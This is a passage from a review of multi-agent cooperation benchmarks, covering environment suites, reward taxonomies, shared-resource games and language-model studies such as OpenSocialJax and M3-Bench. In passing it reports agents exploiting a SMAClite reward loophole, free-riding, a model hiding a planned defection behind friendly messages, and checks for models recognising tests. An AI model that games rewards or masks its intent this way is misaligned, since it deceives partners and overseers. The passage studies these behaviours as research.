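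However, the scores measure less than the category names suggest. In the competitive games the model faces one fixed program, which makes each game a single-agent problem. In Kuhn Poker, a game with three cards and one round of betting, that program plays an equilibrium strategy. Against it, a model that bluffs every time it holds the lowest card loses no more on average than one that never bluffs with it. An opponent that noticed the constant bluffing could exploit it, but this test would not reveal that weakness.

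The mixed-motive games have the opposite problem. Their scores reward cooperation but not protection against defectors. Both players are copies of the same model, so a model that always goes for its own colour in Coin Dilemma would score 100, even though any selfish partner could take advantage of it. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that testing against a varied population would give a fuller picture. Playing each mixed-motive game against a cooperator, a defector and a reciprocator as well as a copy would be an easy way to start.

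### What collections of environments offer

Most researchers choose tasks from existing collections. *PettingZoo* (Terry, Black and colleagues, 2020) introduced a collection that gives many environments the same programming interface, so an algorithm written for one can run in others. This makes it easier to test widely but doesn't ensure a balanced selection. *Revisiting Parameter Sharing in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) counted over 50 environments in PettingZoo but only one cooperative Atari game.

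JaxMARL recommends a minimum set of tasks for each research question. This addresses the problem of papers testing on too few environments. Of the 75 papers that Gorsane and colleagues reviewed, half used only one environment and another 30% used two.

| Research question | Minimum set in JaxMARL |
|---|---|
| Centralised training for cooperation | All SMAX scenarios, Hanabi with 2 to 5 players, Overcooked |
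| Cooperation with unfamiliar partners | Hanabi with 2 players, five Overcooked kitchens |
| General-sum games | Grid versions of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and matching pennies |
| Cooperation with continuous actions | MABrax, a set of robot-control tasks |

The general-sum set is the most limited. Matching pennies is zero-sum, which leaves only one mixed-motive game. That game has one obvious cooperative outcome, so an algorithm could pass without settling a disagreement about what is fair. Rutherford and colleagues recognise the shortage and call for more environments of this kind.

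*BenchMARL* (Bettini, Prorok and Moens, 2023) presents a training library with 101 tasks from five sources and labels each source by its type of cooperation and reward. It labels both Melting Pot and the particle environment "Cooperative + Competitive", though Melting Pot contains many social dilemmas and Lowe and colleagues' original particle tasks contain none. The first published results from BenchMARL covered nine algorithms on three robot tasks with three seeds, so the number of tasks in a library is a poor guide to how widely researchers have tested with it.

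The choice of task also restricts which algorithms a researcher can compare. *MARLlib* (2022) points out that methods built only for cooperation cannot run directly in environments where some agents have competing goals. QMIX, for example, learns a single value for the whole team. In a mixed-motive task, a researcher must either leave QMIX out or give every agent a shared reward, which removes the conflict the researcher meant to study.

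### Defining the social setting by its rewards

Arena, a platform with 35 games from Song, Wojcicki and colleagues (2019), in *Arena*, replaces informal labels with conditions on the rewards. Each game falls under the first condition in this list that it meets:

| Type of reward | Condition |
|---|---|
| Non-learnable | No agent can change its own total reward by changing its policy |
| Isolated | No agent's policy affects another agent's reward |
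| Competitive | No change in one agent's policy alters the sum of all rewards |
| Collaborative | No pair of agents ever has a conflict of interest |
| Mixed | None of the above |

These conditions are better than a test based only on reward values because they depend on how rewards change with behaviour. Under them, the two shops that divide a fixed market correctly count as competitive, and a game in which one player's payoff is always twice the other's counts as collaborative.

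The mixed category is still too broad. It includes both the predator-prey game in which a catch gives three predators a reward of 10 each and the prey a reward of −10, and a game in which two agents' interests conflict once in a thousand steps. The definition requires only that a conflict exists, not that it is large enough to change what a sensible agent would do. Arena lets designers check whether a reward function meets a condition, but a check that relies on test runs can find violations but cannot prove that there are none.

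Designers can also use a different type of reward at each level of a group. In one example, each of four robot ants has an isolated reward for learning to walk, and each team of two has a collaborative reward for pushing a box. A researcher can then change how the teams relate to each other without changing the ants or the physics, which makes it easier to attribute a difference in behaviour to the incentives.

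### Trade-offs in the design of a task

In an abstract game, a researcher can calculate the equilibria and the exact gain from defecting. In a richer simulation, an agent may fail because it cannot see, steer or plan well enough. VS-Bench models did slightly better in three games when given text descriptions instead of images, but they remained far below the reference policy, so perception was only part of the difficulty. Rich simulations also have more loopholes. In a SMAClite battle, agents learned to attack the enemy healer last because they could earn more reward by injuring the units it had healed. They scored 24.6, above the intended maximum of 20. Grid versions of matrix games, such as those in JaxMARL, are a useful compromise because the payoffs stay known while the agents still have to move around and gather resources.

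Symmetric roles simplify comparisons because two agents can swap places without changing the game. Testing ten algorithms against each other and themselves in a two-player game takes 55 pairings if the roles are symmetric and 100 if they differ. The extra tests are necessary for claims about power or fairness. All three mixed-motive games in VS-Bench are symmetric, so they can't be used to test how a model behaves when it depends on its partner more than its partner depends on it.

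Adding agents can change both how algorithms rank and the strategic problem the agents face. In the particle task where agents must cover landmarks, Papadopoulos and colleagues found that QPLEX had the best average of the 11 algorithms with four agents and the worst with eight. In a mixed-motive game, a larger group makes it harder to punish a defector. A player in the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma can retaliate against its partner alone, but when a group harvests shared apples, an agent that responds to overharvesting by taking more hurts everyone.

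Generated maps make memorisation harder, as in SMACv2, but they can change the dilemma. If apple patches vary in size and position, some maps may give each agent its own patch and no reason to compete. Designers should check whether agents can gain by defecting in a sample of generated maps, and report results separately for maps where they can and maps where they can't. Keeping a few fixed maps also makes it easier to find out why an agent failed.

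Computing time and money limit all of these choices. In Papadopoulos and colleagues' tests, one warehouse run took an average of 9 hours with MAA2C and 457 hours with EMC. Faster software can shorten training. Rutherford and colleagues trained QMIX 1,024 times on a particle task in 198 seconds, while older software needed 70 minutes for a single run. For large commercial models, the expense comes from testing, and Xu and colleagues left out Claude 4 Opus because evaluating it would have cost over $1,000. A fast task is a good choice only if it also tests the claim, and there are still few fast general-sum tasks.

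### Do more Prisoner's Dilemma tests help?

Critics of simple dilemmas argue that we would learn little from running more of them about how advanced agents will behave outside the test. The games leave out most of what matters in real interactions, but in a complicated scenario it is hard to separate willingness to cooperate from general reasoning ability. Agents that are bad at pursuing goals may also seem cooperative only because they have not worked out that defecting would benefit them. Language models raise further problems because they were probably trained on text about the famous games, may react to the wording more than the payoffs, and may recognise that they are being tested.

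The proposed alternative is to study the properties that lead to cooperation or conflict. Researchers would measure properties such as altruism, spite, patience, trustworthiness and exploitability in individual agents, and separately study how each one affects groups of agents. They could measure each property with many different tasks, so the result would depend less on any one story or payoff table. They would then run full scenarios to test whether the measured properties predict what a group does.

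This is a good way to explain behaviour, but scenarios would still be needed because properties can combine in unexpected ways. Two agents that each accept a range of fair outcomes may cooperate easily, while two that each insist on a different fair outcome get nothing, even if both pairs score equally well on trustworthiness. The results also depend on which properties researchers choose and how they define them.

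Simple games are most useful as controls, because a researcher can change one incentive and know what a selfish player should do. For example, an agent can play the usual one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma and then a version with the conflict part reduced to a tenth.

| Version | If the other cooperates: cooperate / defect | If the other defects: cooperate / defect | Best selfish choice |
|---|---|---|---|
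| Full conflict | 3 / 5 | 0 / 1 | Defect |
| One-tenth conflict | 3 / 2.75 | 2.25 / 1 | Cooperate |

An agent that defects in the first version and cooperates in the second is responding to its own payoffs. One that cooperates in both may care about the other player, or it may just prefer the first option or the word "cooperate". Swapping the order and names of the actions helps distinguish these explanations. An agent that defects in both has missed an easy gain or wants to finish ahead of the other player, and either would make its behaviour in a richer game hard to interpret. This control is unrealistic, but it takes very little effort, so it is worth running alongside richer tests.

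### From a claim to the tasks that could refute it

Choosing tasks is easier if the researcher starts from a claim about an algorithm and looks for ways it could be wrong:

1. State what the algorithm does, with which partners and under which reward.
2. List other explanations for the same good result.
3. For each explanation, find the simplest task where it predicts something different from the claim.
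4. Check that the task has the intended incentives, by calculation or by training one agent against fixed partners.
5. Choose the measure, the number of seeds and the result that would count as failure before running the test.
6. Repeat the tests that the algorithm passes in a task with richer rules, different roles or more agents.

Suppose a designer wants to test the claim that algorithm A learns reciprocity when it trains on its own payoff, so that it cooperates with partners that cooperate and stops cooperating with those that defect. A repeated Prisoner's Dilemma is a suitable first task. In each round, both players get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and its partner gets 0. If there is a 90% chance of another round after each one, an agent can expect a higher total payoff from cooperating with a reciprocating partner than from defecting.

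| Other explanation | Test | Result that would refute the claim |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates with everyone | A partner that always defects | A keeps cooperating after the first few rounds |
| A follows a fixed sequence | A partner that starts defecting at a random round | A cooperates as often after the change as before |
| A has not learned that defecting can pay | Train A again in the one-shot game | A cooperates as often as in the repeated game |
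| A relies on a convention from training | Tit-for-tat, and copies of A from other runs | Cooperation breaks down |

The one-tenth version is the control. If A fails to cooperate there, it has a basic learning problem, and its other results are weak evidence about reciprocity. The researcher might decide in advance that A passes if, in at least 27 of 30 training runs, it cooperates in at least 80% of rounds with tit-for-tat and at most 10% with a constant defector. A high win rate in SMAC would not count for or against the claim, because no agent there can gain by defecting.

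If A passes, the next test could be Coins, where it has to notice over many steps whose coins its partner is taking. After that, the researcher could use the game with payoffs of (4, 1) and (2, 2), in which two reciprocal agents may disagree about what counts as cooperation. If A fails only in that game, the claim still holds for games with one obvious cooperative outcome, and the researcher should limit it to those games.

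## What changes when the agents are language models?

A language model usually keeps the same weights throughout a test, without gradient updates or a replay buffer, so most of the instability of trained policies disappears. But its behaviour can still change during the test if its prompt includes past rounds or its own notes, and its partners then face a changing agent.

Using language models as agents replaces the old difficulties with new ones. An agent's choices can depend on the wording of the prompt, the format of its memory, whether its training data described the game, and whether it identifies the situation as a possible test. Results can also become impossible to repeat. In *GT-HarmBench*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 short stories built around simple games, but the providers withdrew two of the models before the researchers could rerun them.

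### Shared stocks, from GovSim to OpenSocialJax

In GovSim (Piatti and colleagues, 2024), groups of language-model agents repeatedly choose how much to take from a stock that regrows. The agents often emptied it. *Same Method, Different Task* summarises later work in which better models did not reliably solve the problem. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning models became free-riders in public-goods games. Willis and colleagues (2026) found that populations of newer models reached worse outcomes when they put individual gain first.

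*OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang et al., 2026) tested eight recent models on versions of Clean Up and Harvest with hidden rules. Each episode has five trials of up to 400 steps with the same map and rules, so agents can use what they learned in earlier trials.

In OpenCleanup, agents must lighten dark waste in two stages before they can clear it. There are four basic tools, and an agent's last two pick-ups, in order, form one of 16 pairs. Seven pairs have an effect. Five each clear light waste of one colour, and two lighten waste of any colour. This gives 16 × 15 × 14 × 13 × 12 × 11 × 10, or about 58 million, possible rule sets. But one colour dominates in each episode. If all the waste were that colour, only three of the seven pairs would matter, leaving 3,360 possible rule sets.

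OpenHarvest has apples in five colours and three stages of ripeness. For each colour, hidden rules determine which stage gives the most reward and which allows the fastest regrowth, so there are about 60 million possible rule sets. As in the original game, a patch that agents strip bare never recovers.

At every step, the program sends each agent its view of the map, a record of what its own actions have revealed, and its notes. Agents cannot talk or see one another's scores. After each trial, they rewrite their notes as a short list for the next one. An episode with five agents can take 10,000 model calls, which probably explains why Guo and colleagues used only three seeds.

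Claude Opus 5.5 did best in both environments. The table shows the harvest results for teams of five copies of one model. The last column is the return divided by the points per apple.

| Model | Return per agent | Points per apple | Apples eaten per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 13.5 | 0.84 | 16.1 |
| GPT-6-Sol | 10.2 | 0.73 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 9.3 | 0.69 | 13.5 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 8.9 | 0.66 | 13.5 |
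| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 8.9 | 0.62 | 14.4 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 8.6 | 0.63 | 13.7 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8.4 | 0.61 | 13.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 8.3 | 0.61 | 13.6 |

Claude's return was 63% higher than Gemma's, but it ate only about 18% more apples. Most of its lead came from eating apples at the stage that gave the highest reward. Waiting for that stage takes some restraint, since another agent may eat the apple first, but return is still a poor measure of how well a team protects its stock.

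Every team emptied the orchard before the trial ended. Even a perfect team would do this, because apples left at step 400 are worth nothing, but it would eat the last ones just before then. The GPT and open-weight models stripped the orchard early in every trial. Claude's teams kept it alive much longer, but less so from the third trial on, when almost all their agents concluded that restraint was not worthwhile. One wrote, "Saving apples for regrowth rarely pays; eat the good ones before rivals do". The prompt did not tell the agents that these rivals were copies of the same model.

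In OpenCleanup, Guo and colleagues measured how widely each team shared the cleaning with

effective number of cleaners = 1 / (sum of each agent's squared share)

This gives 5 if all five agents clean equally, and 3.2 if one does half the work and the others an eighth each. The number fell over the trials for nearly every model. A fall can mean either specialisation or free-riding, so the researchers also counted the total waste cleared. Claude and Gemma teams kept cleaning and earning at a high level, which suggests specialisation. Both GPT models, Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek cleaned less in later trials and earned less, which suggests free-riding.

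### One Claude among four other models

Guo and colleagues also formed mixed teams of five agents, one each from Claude Opus 5.5, Qwen3.8-27B, GLM-5.3-Flash, GPT-6-Sol and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. In OpenCleanup, Claude did a growing share of the cleaning while DeepSeek and Qwen almost stopped. Claude earned far less than it did among copies of itself, and the models that cleaned least gained most. The mixed team still collected more apples than any single-model team except Claude's.

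In OpenHarvest, Claude lost its advantage when it was teamed with other models. The mixed team emptied the orchard as fast as the other models did when teamed with copies of themselves, and Claude stopped leaving apples to regrow. Mixing models also lowers scores in one-shot games. Cobben and colleagues found that models reached the best joint outcome 6 percentage points less often with other models than with copies of themselves, and that the most cooperative models lost the most.

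Guo and colleagues present Claude as a cooperator that sacrifices some of its own score for the public good in one environment and gives up in the other. Self-interest could explain both results. To check the incentives, they ran GPT-6-Luna with an extra instruction to care either about the whole group or only about its own score. In OpenHarvest, selfish agents scored higher than cooperators regardless of how many others cooperated. In OpenCleanup, a lone cooperator scored higher than an agent in an entirely selfish team, because apples grow only if somebody cleans. An agent whose partners have stopped cleaning may therefore clean for its own benefit, like a player who yields in Chicken. Telling Claude to clean less, with the same partners, would show whether cleaning lowered its score.

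These runs also show that a few sentences in the prompt can make the same model cooperate or defect. The prompt in the main test tells each agent that only the apples it eats itself count towards its score. An agent that free-rides may be following instructions, so its behaviour is weak evidence about what it would do under another prompt.

### What three seeds can support

Each seed in OpenSocialJax fixes one map and one set of rules. By the rule of thumb used for trained policies, three seeds per model are enough to reliably detect only differences of at least about 2.3 times the spread between seeds. Giving every model the same three seeds helps, but the ranking of the six lowest-scoring models in the harvest table, whose returns range from 8.3 to 9.3, is still weak evidence of which is better.

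Claude's lead is better supported because it appears in both environments. If eight equally good models played three seeds, the chance that the same model came first on all three would be 1 in 64. The published averages do not show whether Claude did.

The evidence that teams exhaust the stock is stronger, since it happened in all 24 episodes with single-model teams. At the 95% confidence level, this rules out an average survival rate above about 12% per episode. For any one model, however, three failures are compatible with a survival rate of up to 63%. The mixed-team results come from three episodes per environment and one combination of models, so they cannot show whether two Claude agents could have protected the orchard together.

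The ranking compares settings as well as models. Claude ran with medium thinking, while DeepSeek ran with thinking off because it otherwise produced very long reasoning.

### The Concordia contest

In the 2024 Concordia contest, all 25 teams had to use the same small model, Gemma 2 9B, and competed on the code around it, such as the code for memory and for processing observations. Agents describe in words what they try to do, and a language model acting as game master decides what happens. Smith and colleagues list five types of scenario and the abilities each is supposed to require.

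| Scenario | What the agents do | Main abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Reality show | Talk, then play games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma | Persuasion, following conventions, discouraging antisocial behaviour, calculation |
| Pub coordination | Agree on a pub despite different tastes and sudden closures | Coordination, persuasion, handling hidden information, using social networks |
| Haggling | Negotiate the price of fruit | Negotiation, calculation |
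| Labour action | Choose whether to strike or keep working | Persuasion, discouraging antisocial behaviour, calculation |
| State formation | Negotiate an alliance between villages against raiders | Negotiation, persuasion |

The final evaluation used 14 scenarios that the teams had not seen, with new background players. As in Melting Pot, the tested agents were sometimes the majority and sometimes the minority. The average score was 0.43 on a scale from 0 (the worst possible result) to 1 (the best). Only five entries clearly beat a simple baseline called the rational agent.

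The organisers ranked the entries by Elo, then had the top five play one another and the rational-agent baseline. The first-round leader came last, behind the baseline, and the fourth-placed entry won. In the first round, the leader had been only 24 Elo points ahead of the eventual winner, which corresponds to winning 53% of comparisons. Other ways of combining the same first-round results placed the winner anywhere from second to 13th. The order depended on both the partners and the ranking method.

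Entries scored 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios labelled as requiring persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. These abilities are hard to separate from the scenarios themselves. Only the pub scenarios are labelled as requiring coordination, so a low coordination score could reflect anything that makes those scenarios difficult, and every scenario type except haggling is labelled as requiring persuasion. The results also depend on one small model from 2024, so they are better evidence about what code can add to a weak model than about the abilities of language models in 2026.

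### When actions, reasons and messages disagree

*M3-Bench* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) scores agents on their actions, the reasons they give and the messages they send. Its 24 tasks form four levels: one-shot games, repeated games, group dilemmas, and games with hidden information or roles. Eleven models and 50 people played with and without messages. Fixed rules score the actions, and Claude Opus 4.5 judges the reasons and messages. Claude Opus 4.5 was also one of the players, but a second judge confirmed the main patterns. The table shows average scores out of 100 on the hardest level.

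| Player | Actions | Stated reasons | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 86.2 | 85.8 | 83.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85.5 | 84.7 | 86.8 |
| GPT-5 pro | 82.2 | 92.0 | 66.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 78.2 | 94.0 | 58.0 |
| People | 80.7 | 77.5 | 84.7 |

Xie and colleagues conclude that reasoning models such as GPT-5 pro and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale think well but communicate poorly, and the table supports this. They also conclude that people are more consistent across the three scores, especially on this level. The averages do not support that claim, since people's scores span 7.2 points, compared with 2.5 for GPT-5.1 and 2.1 for Claude. Similar scores are also not evidence of honesty, since an agent that scores 30 on all three would be perfectly consistent.

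One ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma shows what the extra scores can add. Kimi-K2-Thinking cooperated with GPT-5.1 for nine rounds and defected in the last.

| Rounds | Cooperative actions | Concern for the other in its reasons | Self-interest in its reasons | Commitment in its messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 95 | 88 | 34 | 79 |
| 4–9 | 93 | 71 | 63 | 55 |
| 10 | 12 | 28 | 94 | 22 |

Kimi's actions gave almost no warning of its defection, but well beforehand its stated reasons became more selfish and its promises weaker, while its tone stayed friendly. Defecting on the final move is also what a selfish player should do against a reciprocating partner such as tit-for-tat. A single episode cannot show that stated reasons predict behaviour. That would require testing, over many episodes, whether defection in round 10 is more likely after selfish reasons in round 5. Xie and colleagues acknowledge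 that stated reasons may not match the computation that produced the action.

### Contracts and bargaining

M3-Bench also includes tasks with some parts of a hold-up. In the loan task, the lender hands over money before the borrower decides whether to repay. Another task hides a worker's effort from the employer, a third adds a penalty for breaking a contract, and a fourth has two agents bargain through repeated offers. As described, none of them combines a lasting investment that is worth less elsewhere with later bargaining over the return. An auction in which rival bidders can secretly collude has some features of coopetition, since the bidders gain by colluding but still compete to win.

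Language models also make it easy to describe a contract without enforcing it. Cobben and colleagues added descriptions of binding contracts to the stories in their prompts, but nothing stopped an agent from breaking them. In Chicken, the share of games that ended in a crash rose from 6% to 38%, because models often drove straight on after reading that the other side would swerve. Testing whether contracts prevent hold-up would require a program that enforces them.

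### A disposition or a familiar game?

A model may cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma because it generally tends to cooperate, or because its training data included many discussions of the game. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* tested four older open-weight models in 50-round games without step-by-step reasoning. The table shows how often the first player cooperated.

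| Version of the game | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named Prisoner's Dilemma | 2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| No name, but actions still "Cooperate" and "Defect" | 51% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Actions renamed "Circle" and "Square" | 72% | 52% | 36% | 47% |

The larger models were responding to the words for the actions, not the name of the game. In six randomly generated dilemmas with neutral labels, they cooperated in only 0 to 39% of rounds. Their cooperation in the named game also broke down into mutual defection whenever they played Llama-3-8B, which nearly always defected.

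However, the models did not prove to be skilled selfish players once the game was disguised. Qwen2.5-72B came close to equilibrium play in 42% of 48 random games, and Llama-3-70B in none. Changing the words may have made the game harder to understand as well as harder to recognise.

Cobben and colleagues found large framing effects in newer models. In stories with the structure of a Prisoner's Dilemma, such as one about rival states developing autonomous weapons, both sides cooperated 47% of the time on average. With only the payoffs and no story, both sides defected in 91% of games. Adding explicit payoffs to the stories also made models more selfish in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken.

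A model with stable values can still behave differently in these versions, because the weapons story involves risks to people outside the game, while the bare table contains only two players' points. An agent that cares about those people but not about points could sensibly cooperate in the story and defect when given the table. Models also differ from one another under the same framing, with Claude 4.5 Opus cooperating in 98% of the Prisoner's Dilemma stories and Grok 4.1 Fast in 2%.

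Smaller changes can also affect how much models cooperate. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) warns that a cooperation rate from a single payoff table may reflect the scale of the payoffs or the framing instead of a stable property of the model. Changing the prompt's language sometimes matters as much as changing the model. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) compares neutral, moral and risk-based descriptions of the same Prisoner's Dilemma, and different ways of recording past rounds. Multiplying all payoffs by ten or reformatting the same history should not affect a selfish player that understands the game, so both changes are useful checks.

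Agents may also follow the story in a prompt instead of the rules of the program. *Same Method, Different Task* describes a pilot study, similar to GovSim, in which agents drew on a shared stock. The program always granted requests in full, and no agent could harm another. In one version, agents had to take about 13.75 units per period to stay solvent and could take up to 36. Between 22% and 32%, depending on the model, took too little and went bankrupt. Some restraint was reasonable because the agents could not have known that the shortage was fictional. But the prompt told them about their own reserves, so the bankruptcies suggest that they either held back because shared-resource problems usually call for restraint or managed their reserves badly.

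Hidden rules only partly solve the recognition problem. OpenSocialJax agents cannot know the tool recipes in advance, but their prompt includes the game's name, "Clean Up", and an explanation that cleaning helps everyone. A model could recognise the dilemma immediately and still need time to learn the tools.

Evidence on whether models know they are being tested is also limited. Cobben and colleagues used a language model to search the written reasoning of ten models for signs that they recognised a test and changed their behaviour to pass it. The search found such signs in 0.34% of samples, but it could not detect recognition that a model did not write down.

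A better test of disposition would use the same payoffs in several unfamiliar stories, with neutral action names and options in random order. Cobben and colleagues found that shuffling the options lowered success in a pure coordination game by 10.5 percentage points. Each story should also have a control version with one-tenth of the conflict. If a model cooperates in the controls but its behaviour in the full dilemma changes with the story, the change is probably due to the wording rather than an inability to use the payoffs. When cooperation rates vary more between stories than between models, a benchmark should report each model's range instead of ranking the models by a single number.
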